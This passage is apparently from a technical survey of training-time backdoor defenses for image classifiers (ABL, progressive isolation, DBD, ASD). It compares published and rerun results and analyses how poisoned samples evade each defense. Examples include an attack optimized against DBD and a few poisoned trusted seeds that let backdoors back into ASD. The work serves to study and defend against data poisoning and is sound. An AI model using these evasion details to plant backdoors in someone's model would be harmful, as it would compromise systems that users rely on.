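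Other groups disagree. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, found ABL sensitive to γ and searched six values from 0 to 0.5 for each of six attacks on four datasets. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* searched the same six values, explaining that how fast a network learns a backdoor depends on the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) also calls γ sensitive to the attack but keeps it at 0.5 "for practicality". The original precision test varied γ only against BadNets, so these reports are more informative about other attacks.

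Such a search is easy for a researcher who planted the backdoor and can measure the attack success rate at each value, but a real defender doesn't have the trigger. Ishida and colleagues could choose their flood level by measuring accuracy on held-out validation data, but a model with a working backdoor also has high clean accuracy. A defender can therefore use validation data to tell whether γ is too large for the network to learn the clean task, but not whether the isolated images are poisoned. Comparisons that report ABL at its best γ give it an advantage it would lack in practice. Even with this advantage, ABL left WaNet with a 56% attack success rate in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a larger network than the one Li and colleagues used.

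Other methods have this problem too. *BackdoorBench* (2024) varied one important setting of each defense it tested, including ABL, and concluded that most attacks and defenses are sensitive to a few such settings. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* itself uses local gradient ascent for a different purpose, to train a reference model on a subset that is already rich in poisoned samples. It sets γ to only 0.01, and raising γ to 0.02 made the method misplace poisoned samples whose triggers vary, especially those from the input-aware attack.

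A higher isolation rate catches more poisoned samples but also puts more clean ones in the unlearning set. Li and colleagues tried rates from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10. Higher rates reduced attack success further but also lowered clean accuracy, and rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks. When 10% of the data is poisoned, at least half of the images isolated at a 20% rate are clean. Defenders who use the usual 1% rate assume that the poisoning rate is much higher than 1%.

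The turning epoch, when ABL stops isolating samples and moves to its next stage, seems to matter less. Li and colleagues recommend choosing an epoch where the average loss has stabilized. They compared epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40 at a poisoning rate of 10%. The final attack success rate ranged from 1% to 4% for BadNets and from 18% to 25% for the input-aware attack, with the highest input-aware rate at epoch 10. Plain filtering becomes less accurate as the network fits more clean images, so these results are consistent with their claim that the ascent preserves the gap between clean and poisoned losses.

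None of these settings helps if the poisoned samples don't have the lowest loss. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* ran ABL for 10 epochs and isolated 5% of the data. With 5% of the data poisoned, ABL caught 95% of the poisoned samples from one attack and essentially none from another.

### Refining the isolated set

In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) use ABL's ranking only as a starting point. They note that a single ranking can be wrong because some poisoned samples keep a high loss and because some classes have higher average losses than others. Their method, progressive isolation, takes small groups from the two ends of the ranking and uses them to learn which parts of the network respond to the trigger.

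They first train with local gradient ascent, for 200 epochs instead of ABL's 20. The 1% of samples with the lowest loss become a poisoned seed set, and the 20% with the highest loss become a benign seed set. The method then examines the network's channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. It gives every channel a discrepancy score,

d = (highest response in the poisoned seed set) − (μ + 3σ),

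where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's responses in the benign seed set. Suppose that benign images have a mean response of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the highest response in the poisoned seed set is 2.0, the score is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. A large score suggests that the channel responds to the trigger.

In each layer, the method keeps the channels with the largest scores. For each image in the training set, it adds up their responses, then divides the totals into a high group and a low group with a standard clustering algorithm. The high group is the new estimate of the poisoned set. The method adds the low group to the benign seed set and repeats the process, eight times by default. The poisoned seed set stays the same. With more benign images, the estimates of μ and σ improve, so the method can choose channels that separate the groups better.

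Multiple passes are essential at high poisoning rates. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the first pass wrongly flagged about 30% of the clean images on average. The following table shows the attack success rate after the full defense, by number of passes.

| Passes | BadNets | Blend | Trojan | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 50.5% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
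| 3 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them at a 5% poisoning rate, progressive isolation found an average of 99.95% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. ABL found 90.64% and wrongly flagged 1.07%. At these rates, in an attack with 2,500 poisoned images, ABL would miss about 234 and wrongly flag about 508 clean images, while progressive isolation would miss about one and wrongly flag about 29. The 234 missed images could be enough to plant a backdoor if a defender only discarded the flagged ones. Chen, Wu and Zhou must have let ABL isolate more than its usual 1% of the training set for this comparison, since 1% is 500 images, which could include at most 20% of the 2,500 poisoned ones.

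They also tested how much the method depends on a pure poisoned seed set by replacing between 20% and 80% of it with randomly chosen benign images. Even at 80%, the method found at least 99.7% of the poisoned samples in all five attacks they tried and wrongly flagged at most 0.62% of the clean ones. Part of the reason is that the formula uses the highest response in the seed set, which benign images distort much less than they would an average.

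The method may not need local gradient ascent. Plain filtering on CIFAR-10 produced a set that was 74% clean, which is within the range of contamination that progressive isolation tolerated. But the contamination test used random clean images, whereas plain filtering selects unusually easy ones, which may share strong features that the method could mistake for a trigger. The method also needs a reliable benign seed set, which the test did not vary. If the network fits an attack slowly, poisoned samples could be among the 20% with the highest loss, and the method would then treat the trigger as a normal feature.

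Chen, Wu and Zhou varied the poisoning rate from 5% to 30% for BadNets, Blend, Trojan and the input-aware attack. The method found at least 98.4% of the poisoned samples in every case, with slightly more errors at higher rates. At 5%, a seed set of 500 images can still consist entirely of poisoned samples. The contamination test always left at least 100 poisoned images in the seed set, so it doesn't show what happens when the loss ranking finds only a few poisoned images or none.

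## Decoupled training, where poisoned samples have high loss

ABL and progressive isolation look for poisoned samples among the lowest losses, which works only if the network fits the trigger early. Huang and colleagues' decoupling-based defense (DBD) instead treats a low loss as a sign of clean data. It first trains most of the network without labels, so that the network cannot connect the trigger with the target class. A poisoned sample then looks like an ordinary mislabeled one, and its loss stays high.

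### Why the signal reverses

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a small final part, usually one linear layer, which turns the features into class probabilities. Ordinary training adjusts both at once. If a photo of a dog has a patch in the corner and the label "cat", the extractor can learn to represent the patch, and the linear layer can learn to connect it to "cat".

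Huang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and with the label-consistent attack, then trained one ResNet-18 normally, on images and labels, and another with self-supervised learning, which uses only the images. In two-dimensional maps of the networks' features, the poisoned images formed their own cluster in the first network but lay close to images of their true class in the second.

A linear layer gives similar probabilities to images with similar features. If the triggered dog lies among thousands of ordinary dogs in feature space, the layer cannot give it a high probability of "cat" without misclassifying many of those dogs. The probability of "cat" therefore stays low and the loss stays high.

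Two-dimensional maps can distort distances, but the losses support the same conclusion. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and "cat" as the target class, about a third of the images labeled "cat" were poisoned. Of the 1,500 images with this label that had the highest loss, 91% were poisoned for BadNets, 87% for Blend and 99% for WaNet.

The reversal depends on training the extractor without labels. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with an extractor trained with labels and left the other steps of DBD unchanged, the BadNets, Blend and WaNet attacks all succeeded at least 98% of the time. The defense still kept the samples with the lowest loss, but these presumably included the poisoned ones.

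### The three stages

The first stage uses SimCLR, a common self-supervised method. It makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, flipping, color changes and blurring, and trains the network to recognize which copies belong together. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where z stands for the features of a copy, s measures how similar two sets of features are, and τ is a constant. A batch of 512 images gives 1,024 copies, so the network has to pick out each copy's partner from 1,023 candidates. Huang and colleagues argue that the strong alterations damage the trigger, so that the network cannot learn it. They run this stage for 100 epochs.

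In the second stage, DBD freezes the extractor and trains the linear layer for ten epochs on the whole training set with the labels as given, including the poisoned ones. It then ranks all samples by loss. The half with the lowest loss becomes the clean pool and keeps its labels, and the other half becomes the suspect pool. With 2,500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the suspect pool of 25,000 must contain at least 22,500 clean ones. But the clean pool can contain very few poisoned images. Huang and colleagues counted 8 for BadNets, 6 for Blend and 38 for WaNet.

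The third stage trains the whole network, including the extractor, for another 190 epochs with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that learns from both labeled and unlabeled images. For each image in the suspect pool, the current model predicts a label, and training moves the model's output toward that label. A model without the backdoor should predict "dog" for the triggered dog, so training on that image can even teach the model to ignore the trigger. DBD ranks the samples again after every epoch and updates the two pools.

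This last stage restores most of the accuracy lost by freezing the extractor. Under BadNets, clean accuracy rose from 82.3% after the linear layer's training to 92.4% at the end. Retraining only the linear layer on the clean pool, without the suspect images, lowered clean accuracy to 78.9%.

### A loss with a ceiling

DBD trains the linear layer and ranks the samples using symmetric cross-entropy, a loss that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random, symmetric cross-entropy raised test accuracy from 78.7% to 85.3%.

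Let qₖ be 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class, and let pₖ be the model's probability for class k. Ordinary cross-entropy is −Σ qₖ log pₖ. The reversed term swaps the two:

−Σ pₖ log qₖ.

For the given label, log 1 is zero, so that class drops out of the sum. For every other class, log 0 is minus infinity, and Wang and colleagues replace it with a finite constant, −C. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the given label, so the reversed term is

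C(1 − p).

It ranges from 0 to C. DBD adds it to one tenth of the ordinary cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues set C to 4 or 6. The table uses C = 9.21, which is −log 0.0001. Half of that is about 4.6, which matches the splitting threshold in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

| Probability p of the given label | Cross-entropy | Reversed term | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
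| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 4.67 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 9.03 | 9.42 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 9.21 | 10.59 |

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few extreme samples can stretch its scale. In the table, the sample with p = 0.02 has only 28% of the largest cross-entropy but 98% of the largest reversed term. The reversed term has an upper limit of C, so samples with badly fitting labels all have values near C, and a threshold of C/2 always corresponds to p = 0.5.

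However, the ceiling does not change the order of the samples, because all three losses fall as p rises. For any one trained model, DBD would keep the same 25,000 images whichever loss it used. The choice of loss can affect DBD only by changing how the linear layer trains.

That effect comes from how strongly each sample affects the model's updates. Cross-entropy pushes up the score of the given label with a strength of 1 − p, and the reversed term does so with a strength of Cp(1 − p). For a badly fitting label with p = 0.02, the strengths are 0.98 and 0.18. For an uncertain one with p = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 2.3. Cross-entropy therefore has the strongest effect on the labels that fit worst, which in DBD should include the poisoned ones, whereas the reversed term has little effect on them. Wang and colleagues kept some cross-entropy because they found that the reversed term converged slowly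 on its own.

They also proved that the reversed term tolerates random labeling errors. For one image, its values over all K possible labels add up to C(K − 1), whatever the model predicts. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other classes, the expected loss of a model becomes

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (its expected loss on correct labels) + Cη.

The model with the lowest loss on correct labels therefore also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones, as long as η is below 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten classes. Backdoor poisoning does not meet these conditions, because all the wrong labels are the same class. A second part of the proof covers errors that favor certain classes, but it assumes that some model fits the correct labels perfectly. DBD's linear layer on frozen features reaches only about 82% accuracy, so the proof is a reason to try this loss but doesn't guarantee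 that it will work.

In practice, the gain varies by attack. Huang and colleagues measured attack success right after training the linear layer, before any splitting. Switching from ordinary to symmetric cross-entropy reduced attack success from 12.2% to 6.2% for Blend, but only from 5.2% to 5.1% for BadNets. Two other losses designed for noisy labels worked about as well in the full defense.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* goes further and drops the cross-entropy part, keeping only the reversed term. In its plots of DBD's losses under Blend, clean and poisoned samples overlapped strongly with cross-entropy, less with the symmetric version, and least with the reversed term alone. Some of this visible difference may come from the stretched scale, but using only the reversed term also changed which samples DBD kept, and a change of scale cannot do that. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the poisoned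 share of the clean pool fell from 11.6% to 6.6% for Blend and from 11.6% to 4.2% for the input-aware attack.

That was not enough to make the defense work. Blend's success rate fell only from 99.9% to 96.8%, since about 1,660 poisoned images kept their labels. The input-aware attack's success rate fell from 83.2% to 53.3%, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.5 points. The reversed term is more useful to a defense that splits at a fixed threshold, such as HARVEY, which *Two Sides of the Same Coin* proposes.

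### Original results and reruns

In the original experiments, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DBD reduced the success rates of three dirty-label attacks, BadNets, Blend and WaNet, from at least 98% to at most 1.7%. It also kept the success rate of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack below 0.5%. Clean accuracy under the dirty-label attacks was 2 to 3 points lower than without a defense. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the dirty-label attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that DBD still prevented backdoors at a poisoning rate of 20%.

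Huang and colleagues also tested an attack designed against DBD. The attacker trains a self-supervised extractor on the clean data, then optimizes a trigger covering the whole image so that poisoned images cluster together in the extractor's feature space. This attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on an undefended network and 1.0% of the time against DBD. They suggest that a trigger optimized for one extractor works poorly on another with different starting weights.

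Two other groups used DBD as a baseline and got much worse results. The table shows attack success rates after the defense for dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. All three groups used ResNet-18 and put half of the training set in each pool. Refool, which appears in one rerun, uses triggers that imitate reflections.

| Attack | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | *Two Sides of the Same Coin* |
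|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.0% | 0.8% | 14.7% |
| Blend | 1.7% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| WaNet | 0.4% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Input-aware | not tested | 100% | 83.2% |
| Trojan | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| Refool | not tested | 0.5% | not tested |

Gao and colleagues report an average of 17.0% for DBD over six attacks, one of them clean-label. Nearly all of that average comes from the input-aware attack, and their other results are close to the original ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports an average of 73.0%, also over six attacks, one of them clean-label, although the six rates it lists average 68.8%. Either way, DBD failed against most of the attacks in that comparison.

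The most obvious difference is the poisoning rate. Like Huang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set in the dirty-label attacks, while *Two Sides of the Same Coin* poisoned 10%. The higher rate may have made the task harder, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because the input-aware attack defeated DBD at 5% and Huang and colleagues reported success at 20%. The choice of attacks also matters, since Huang and colleagues tested neither the input-aware attack nor Trojan.

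Results also differ between groups for the same attack. On 30-class subsets of ImageNet with 5% of samples poisoned, Huang and colleagues measured a 0.2% attack success rate for Blend after DBD, whereas Gao and colleagues measured 100%. The input-aware attack failed completely in Gao and colleagues' test. This suggests that DBD's success depends on details of the data or training that none of the three papers isolates. The length of the first stage may be one of them, because both reruns trained SimCLR for 1,000 epochs instead of 100.

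The fixed half split alone does not explain the failures. At a 10% poisoning rate, the suspect pool holds 25,000 images, so a correct ranking would put all 5,000 poisoned images in it. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the suspect pool caught about 85% of them under BadNets and WaNet, but only 42% under Blend and the input-aware attack. A random split would have caught 50%, so under those two attacks the low-loss half contained a slightly higher share of poisoned images than the original training set.

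The failure was worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes. For every dirty-label attack, the suspect pool contained less than 5% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Poisoned samples had some of the lowest losses, as they would in ordinary training, so a rule that treats low-loss samples as clean kept nearly all of them.

### How the backdoor can get back in

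Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to the second stage. The linear layer trains for ten epochs on every sample with its given label, so if the frozen features contain any trace of the trigger, the layer can learn to associate it with the target class. The loss on poisoned samples then falls, some of them enter the clean pool, and the third stage trains the whole network on them with their given labels.

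This requires the network to represent the trigger after the first stage, which SimCLR does not prevent. In a batch of 512 images with 10% poisoned, about 51 carry the trigger. If the trigger remains visible after cropping and blurring, a network that represents it can match one augmented copy of a poisoned image to the other by choosing among about 101 candidates instead of 1,023. Representing the trigger would therefore lower SimCLR's loss, even without labels. The network may learn a pattern spread over the whole image, as in Blend, more easily than a small patch that cropping can remove.

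The evidence for the explanation is indirect. In the original experiments with symmetric cross-entropy, BadNets, Blend and WaNet had success rates between 5% and 7% right after the second stage, so training on all labels did not plant a strong backdoor in those cases. Measuring the input-aware attack's success rate at the same point would test the explanation directly.

The third stage could make a small initial error grow. DBD ranks the samples again after each epoch, so once the model begins to learn the backdoor and gives poisoned samples lower losses, more of them enter the clean pool. The model then learns the backdoor better. This loop could explain why the clean pool had a higher share of poisoned images than the training set.

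Poisoned images with correct labels may also get past DBD. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* poisons 5,000 images chosen at random from all classes, so about 500 already belong to the target class. Their features fit their labels, so their loss is low even if the extractor ignores the trigger completely. DBD should therefore put them in the clean pool, where they may be enough to plant a backdoor.

This could also explain part of the gap between the papers. Under BadNets, the clean pool in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* had about 730 poisoned images, and those 500 could make up most of them. Huang and colleagues found only 8. If they had chosen their 2,500 images the same way, about 250 would have come from the target class, and most of those should have had low losses. So they probably poisoned few or no images of that class, which would make their test easier for DBD. But correctly labeled images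 cannot explain the Blend result, where about 2,900 poisoned images entered the clean pool.

### Training time

DBD is slow mainly because of its self-supervised stage. Gao and colleagues measured an average of 45,850 seconds on CIFAR-10, or nearly 13 hours, compared with 3,200 seconds for ABL. Self-supervised training with SimCLR took 30,000 of DBD's seconds, the linear layer took 80, and the semi-supervised stage took 15,770. On different hardware, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* measured 19.25 hours for DBD, 0.56 for ABL and 0.52 for normal training. On Tiny-ImageNet, DBD took 114 hours and ABL about 3.5.

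Both measurements used 1,000 epochs of SimCLR. With the 100 epochs that Huang and colleagues recommend, the first stage would take about 3,000 seconds at the speed Gao and colleagues measured, and the whole defense would take about 18,850 seconds. That is still six times as long as one run of ABL. But Gao and colleagues ran DBD with fixed settings and searched six values of γ for ABL. If each value needs a full run, the search takes 19,200 seconds, about as long as the shorter version of DBD.

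## Splitting the dataset adaptively by loss and by loss reduction

DBD can let a backdoor in because it trains its linear layer on every label, including the poisoned ones. Gao and colleagues designed the adaptively splitting dataset-based defense (ASD) to avoid this step. ASD starts from a few images the defender trusts and gradually accepts more labels. For the first 90 of its 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, it treats a low loss as a sign of clean data, as DBD does. It then switches to measuring how far each sample's loss falls when a copy of the model trains briefly on all the labels.

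### A common description of the defenses

Gao and colleagues describe ABL, DBD and their own method as different ways of dividing a training set into a clean pool and a suspect pool, which they call the polluted pool. Designing such a defense means choosing how to fill the pools at the start, whether to change them later, and how to use the suspect samples.

| | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
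| Filling the pools | Fast | Slow, after self-supervised training | Fast, from trusted images |
| Changing them later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use of suspect samples | Unlearning | Training without labels | Training without labels |
| Search for hard clean samples | No | No | Yes |

They criticize ABL for choosing its samples only once. A poisoned sample that ends up on the clean side stays there, and unlearning a clean sample that was wrongly isolated can destroy useful features. But this description fits ABL only loosely, because ABL leaves most of the poisoned samples outside its small isolated set and so never has a clean pool of the kind DBD and ASD have.

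In ASD, the model always trains on the sum of two losses,

L = L_s(clean pool, with labels) + λ L_u(suspect pool, without labels),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Like DBD, ASD uses MixMatch for this. The two methods differ mainly in how a sample gets into the clean pool.

### From 100 trusted images to half the training set

The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class, or 100 on CIFAR-10, and the suspect pool starts as the entire training set. During a 60-epoch warm-up, ASD regularly adds the samples with the lowest loss in each class to the clean pool. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, which reran the defense, describes adding the five lowest-loss samples every ten epochs. Even if that means five per class, the clean pool would hold only about 400 images after the warm-up.

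Poisoned samples should have a high loss during this time, as in DBD, because the model learns what each class looks like from trusted images and unlabeled ones. Turner and colleagues looked for poisoned images among those with the highest loss under a small clean classifier, but missed most of them. ASD instead uses the samples with the lowest loss, and needs only a few that are very likely to be clean.

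Gao and colleagues at first select samples within each class because the early model is weak and does better on some classes than others. If it already recognizes ships but confuses cats with dogs, the lowest losses in the whole dataset would belong mostly to ships. Adding those samples would make the pool lopsided, so the model would predict "ship" more readily and the losses on ships would fall further. Selecting within each class is meant to prevent this collapse.

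The drawback is that every class, including the target class, must supply its quota. If a dirty-label attack poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 with images from other classes, 7,500 images carry the target label and 2,500 of them are poisoned. A quota of a few dozen is easy to fill with clean images, but a quota of half the class would be 3,750. Even with a perfect ranking, the clean pool would then need three quarters of the 5,000 clean images, including many with a high loss. At a poisoning rate of 10%, half the class would be 5,000 images, equal to the number of clean ones, and at any higher rate the clean pool would have to include poisoned images.

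After the warm-up, ASD therefore drops the quotas. From epoch 60 to epoch 90, the clean pool is the half of the training set with the lowest loss, regardless of class. By then the model is accurate enough that no class should vanish from the pool, and a class with many high-loss samples can contribute fewer samples to it. Both stages rank samples by symmetric cross-entropy, which ASD adopts from DBD.

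The split adapts which samples are in each pool, but each pool's share stays at one half. As in DBD, the suspect pool must therefore include many clean images, at least 47% of all clean images when 5% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* measured a false positive rate of 47% and a recall of 100% for ASD against a patch attack at a 5% poisoning rate, but recall fell to 12% at a rate of 0.3%.

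### Hard clean samples

After 90 epochs, the model was still slightly less accurate on clean images than a normally trained one. Gao and colleagues suspected that some clean samples never reached the clean pool, and checked by plotting the loss of every training sample under BadNets. Most clean samples had a loss near zero, but some had losses as high as the poisoned samples, so no loss threshold could separate clean from poisoned samples.

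They call these hard clean samples, meaning the clean samples with the largest losses under the current model at a given epoch, so the same photograph can be hard at epoch 90 and easy at epoch 110.

A rule that accepts only low-loss samples tends to keep the loss of hard samples high. For example, if the model misclassifies a correctly labeled photo of a cat from behind as a dog, the photo has a high loss, so it goes into the suspect pool and loses its label. MixMatch then trains the model toward its own prediction, "dog", which reinforces the mistake. The same treatment is right for a dog image that contains the trigger and is labeled "cat", because the prediction "dog" is correct and the label is false.

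### How the meta-split works

For the remaining 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, ASD replaces the ranking by loss with a method Gao and colleagues call the meta-split. The name refers to meta-learning, a family of methods in which a trial update of a model guides the real training. At each epoch, the meta-split works as follows.

1. ASD records the loss of every training sample under the current model, whose weights are θ.
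2. It makes a copy of the model and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole training set with all labels as given, using ordinary cross-entropy. Only the last three layers of the copy change. The result is a "virtual model" with weights θ′.
3. It computes every sample's loss again under the virtual model and takes the difference, d(x, y) = ℓ(x, y; θ) − ℓ(x, y; θ′).
4. The half of the training set with the smallest d becomes the clean pool, and the rest becomes the suspect pool.
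5. ASD throws the virtual model away and trains the real one on the new pools.

The copy learns from poisoned labels and may well acquire the backdoor, but this does no direct harm because the real model never receives its weights. DBD, by contrast, keeps the layer it trains on all the labels.

The following numbers are invented to show the effect on three samples, all under an attack whose target class is "cat".

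| Sample | Loss before | Loss after | Reduction d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and easy: a typical ship, labeled "ship" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Clean and hard: a cat from behind, labeled "cat" | 4.10 | 4.15 | −0.05 |
| Poisoned: a dog with a patch, labeled "cat" | 3.90 | 0.30 | 3.60 |

The poisoned dog has a lower loss than the hard cat, so any loss threshold that admits the cat also admits the dog. Loss reduction separates them, because the cat and the ship have similarly small reductions and the dog has a much larger one. One epoch raises the probability the model assigns to "cat" from 2% to 74% for the dog, while for the cat it stays below 2%. The easy ship's reduction is small because its loss is already 0.05 and can hardly fall further.

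Gao and colleagues observed this pattern with BadNets. Over one epoch of training with labels, losses fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the hard clean ones. By the end of ASD's training, the real model's losses on clean and poisoned samples were clearly separated.

The quota of one half, or 25,000 images, limits how many hard samples can enter the clean pool, because tens of thousands of easy images have reductions close to zero. A hard image whose loss falls from 4.1 to 3.8 has a reduction of 0.3, so an easy image would probably be chosen over it. The meta-split therefore favors hard samples whose loss stays the same or rises. It still clearly improves on ranking by loss. Gao and colleagues counted how many of the 5,000 hardest clean samples were in the clean pool over the last 30 epochs, and ASD had many more than DBD, while both had similarly few poisoned samples.

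### The fast-fitting assumption in another form

The meta-split uses the same assumption as ABL, that a network fits poisoned samples faster than clean ones. If a poisoned sample and a hard clean one start with the same loss, the poisoned sample should have the lower loss after the extra epoch, and therefore the larger reduction. Unlike ABL, which applies the assumption to an untrained network and compares losses, the meta-split applies it to a trained network and compares changes in loss.

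The trigger has less competition here than in an untrained network, which still has to learn all the ordinary features of the clean data. After 90 epochs of ASD, the model has already learned most of those features. An easy image whose label has a probability of 0.95 pushes on its label's score with a strength of 0.05, while a poisoned image at 0.02 pushes with a strength of 0.98, about twenty times as hard. Hard clean images push just as strongly as poisoned ones, but they are hard for different reasons, so their pushes have little in common, whereas the pushes from 2,500 images with the same trigger add up.

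But if the trigger is faint or rare, the copy may not learn it in one epoch. The loss on the poisoned samples then doesn't fall much, and they look like hard clean ones. Because only three layers are trained, the copy can also learn the trigger only if the frozen earlier layers pass on some trace of it. The meta-split therefore has the same weakness that ASD was designed to avoid in DBD.

If the real model has already learned the backdoor, the meta-split has the opposite problem and would accept poisoned samples along with the easy clean images. The poisoned samples' loss is already near zero before the copy trains, so training can barely reduce it. The meta-split can therefore tell hard clean samples from poisoned ones only if the earlier stages have kept the model from learning the backdoor.

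*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* lists ASD among the methods that depend on early learning of the backdoor. This is accurate for the meta-split but misleading for the first 90 epochs, because samples whose trigger the model learns slowly stay at a high loss and are easier to exclude. ASD as a whole works only if the protected model does not learn the backdoor and an unprotected copy learns it within one epoch.

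*Two Sides of the Same Coin* also uses the name "meta-splitting" for an unrelated step in its method, HARVEY. That step uses an early reference model to recover clean images from a set of suspected samples and does not involve loss reduction.

### Results and the role of each stage

Gao and colleagues tested ASD with ResNet-18 against BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack, Refool and the label-consistent attack. The label-consistent attack poisoned 25% of the target class, which is 2.5% of CIFAR-10, and the other five poisoned 5% of the training set. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, each averaged over the six attacks.

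| Dataset | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 2.1% | 91.5% / 17.0% | 93.3% / 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% / 99.9% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 90.8% / 33.4% | 97.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0% / 90.1% | 80.2% / 0.5% | 82.0% / 18.4% | 82.7% / 0.3% |

WaNet on CIFAR-10 had the highest success rate of any attack against ASD across the three datasets, at 1.7%. The input-aware attack, which defeated DBD completely on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, succeeded against ASD 1.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and never on GTSRB.

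ASD's main gain over ABL is in clean accuracy. Both defenses nearly eliminated the attacks on CIFAR-10, and ASD's accuracy stayed above 93% in all six cases. ABL's accuracy fell to 84.1% under WaNet and 82.7% under Refool, even with settings tuned to each attack. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop to clean images in ABL's isolated set, which it then unlearns.

On the ImageNet subset, ASD was more accurate on average than the undefended model. Gao and colleagues credit this to ASD's use of poisoned images without their labels, but the semi-supervised training itself may explain much of the gain. DBD also uses MixMatch, and it was two points more accurate on average than the undefended model, even though some attacks on it succeeded.

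ASD has an advantage over ABL and DBD because it gets 100 trusted images and they get none. The paper also compares ASD with two methods that repair a model after training, each given 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, left an average attack success rate of 75.8%. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the model under the guidance of a second network, reduced the rate to 5.3% but lowered accuracy to 83.5%. On this evidence, a small trusted set helps more during training than a much larger one does afterward.

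Gao and colleagues removed the stages of ASD in turn to test whether all were needed, and found that they protect against different failures. Without the class-by-class warm-up, the small clean pool can become unbalanced before the model is accurate enough to rank the whole training set. The split across all classes enlarges the pool quickly, and it keeps the attack success rate down because it does not have to take a quota of samples from the target class. Without the meta-split, the defense still resists the backdoor but does not close the remaining gap in clean accuracy. The meta-split therefore mainly improves clean accuracy, and a defender who doubts that the model will learn a trigger quickly could stop before it and lose little accuracy.

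The meta-split also works inside another defense, DBD. Gao and colleagues ran DBD's semi-supervised stage for ten epochs and then replaced its ranking with the meta-split. The stage needed 25 epochs instead of 190 and ended with 91% clean accuracy and a 4% attack success rate. The accuracy matches DBD's usual level, but the attack success rate is higher than DBD's own rates on CIFAR-10, which were all below 1% in the cases where it works.

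### Training time

ASD took 9,990 seconds on CIFAR-10, or just under three hours. The warm-up took 4,980 seconds, the split across classes 2,490 and the meta-split stage 2,520. Each epoch took about 83 seconds in the first two stages and 84 in the last, so training the extra copy adds almost no time, probably partly because only three layers change.

The total is about three times that of a single ABL run, half that of an ABL search over six values of γ, and less than a quarter of DBD's. On the ImageNet subset, ASD took 27,030 seconds and DBD 223,100.

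The rerun in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* found a smaller advantage. ASD took 8.4 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.2 for DBD, 4.6 for ABL and 3.8 for training without a defense.

### Where the trusted images come from

Ten images per class is a modest requirement for CIFAR-10, where anyone can check 100 photographs in a few minutes. But the accuracy of that check matters a great deal. Gao and colleagues tested seed sets containing one to four poisoned images. With four, Blend succeeded 99.9% of the time and the label-consistent attack 98.9%, about as often as with no defense.

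Four poisoned images among the seeds make up 4% of the labels the model has at the start, whereas four in a training set of 50,000 would have little effect. Every poisoned image carries the target label, so if the four replace clean seeds, they are four of only ten examples of that class. The model can learn the trigger from them, which then lowers the loss on all the other poisoned images. The warm-up selects low-loss images within the target class, so it adds more poisoned images to the clean pool, and each addition strengthens the backdoor.

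A defender therefore cannot safely draw the seeds from the training set. In a dirty-label attack at 5%, a third of the images with the target label are poisoned. Ten images drawn at random from that label have about a 44% chance of including at least four poisoned ones. The chance is about 22% for the label-consistent attack when it poisons 25% of the class. Inspecting the images would expose many dirty-label samples, since their labels are visibly wrong, but it is less reliable against a clean-label attack with a faint trigger, where each image matches its label. The safest seeds come from a source the attacker could not reach.

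Gao and colleagues also describe a version of ASD that takes its seeds from another standard dataset, so the defender needs no verified images from the training data. This is probably easiest for everyday categories such as cats and ships, which appear in many public collections. A company with unusual categories, such as defects in its own products, may find no suitable dataset.

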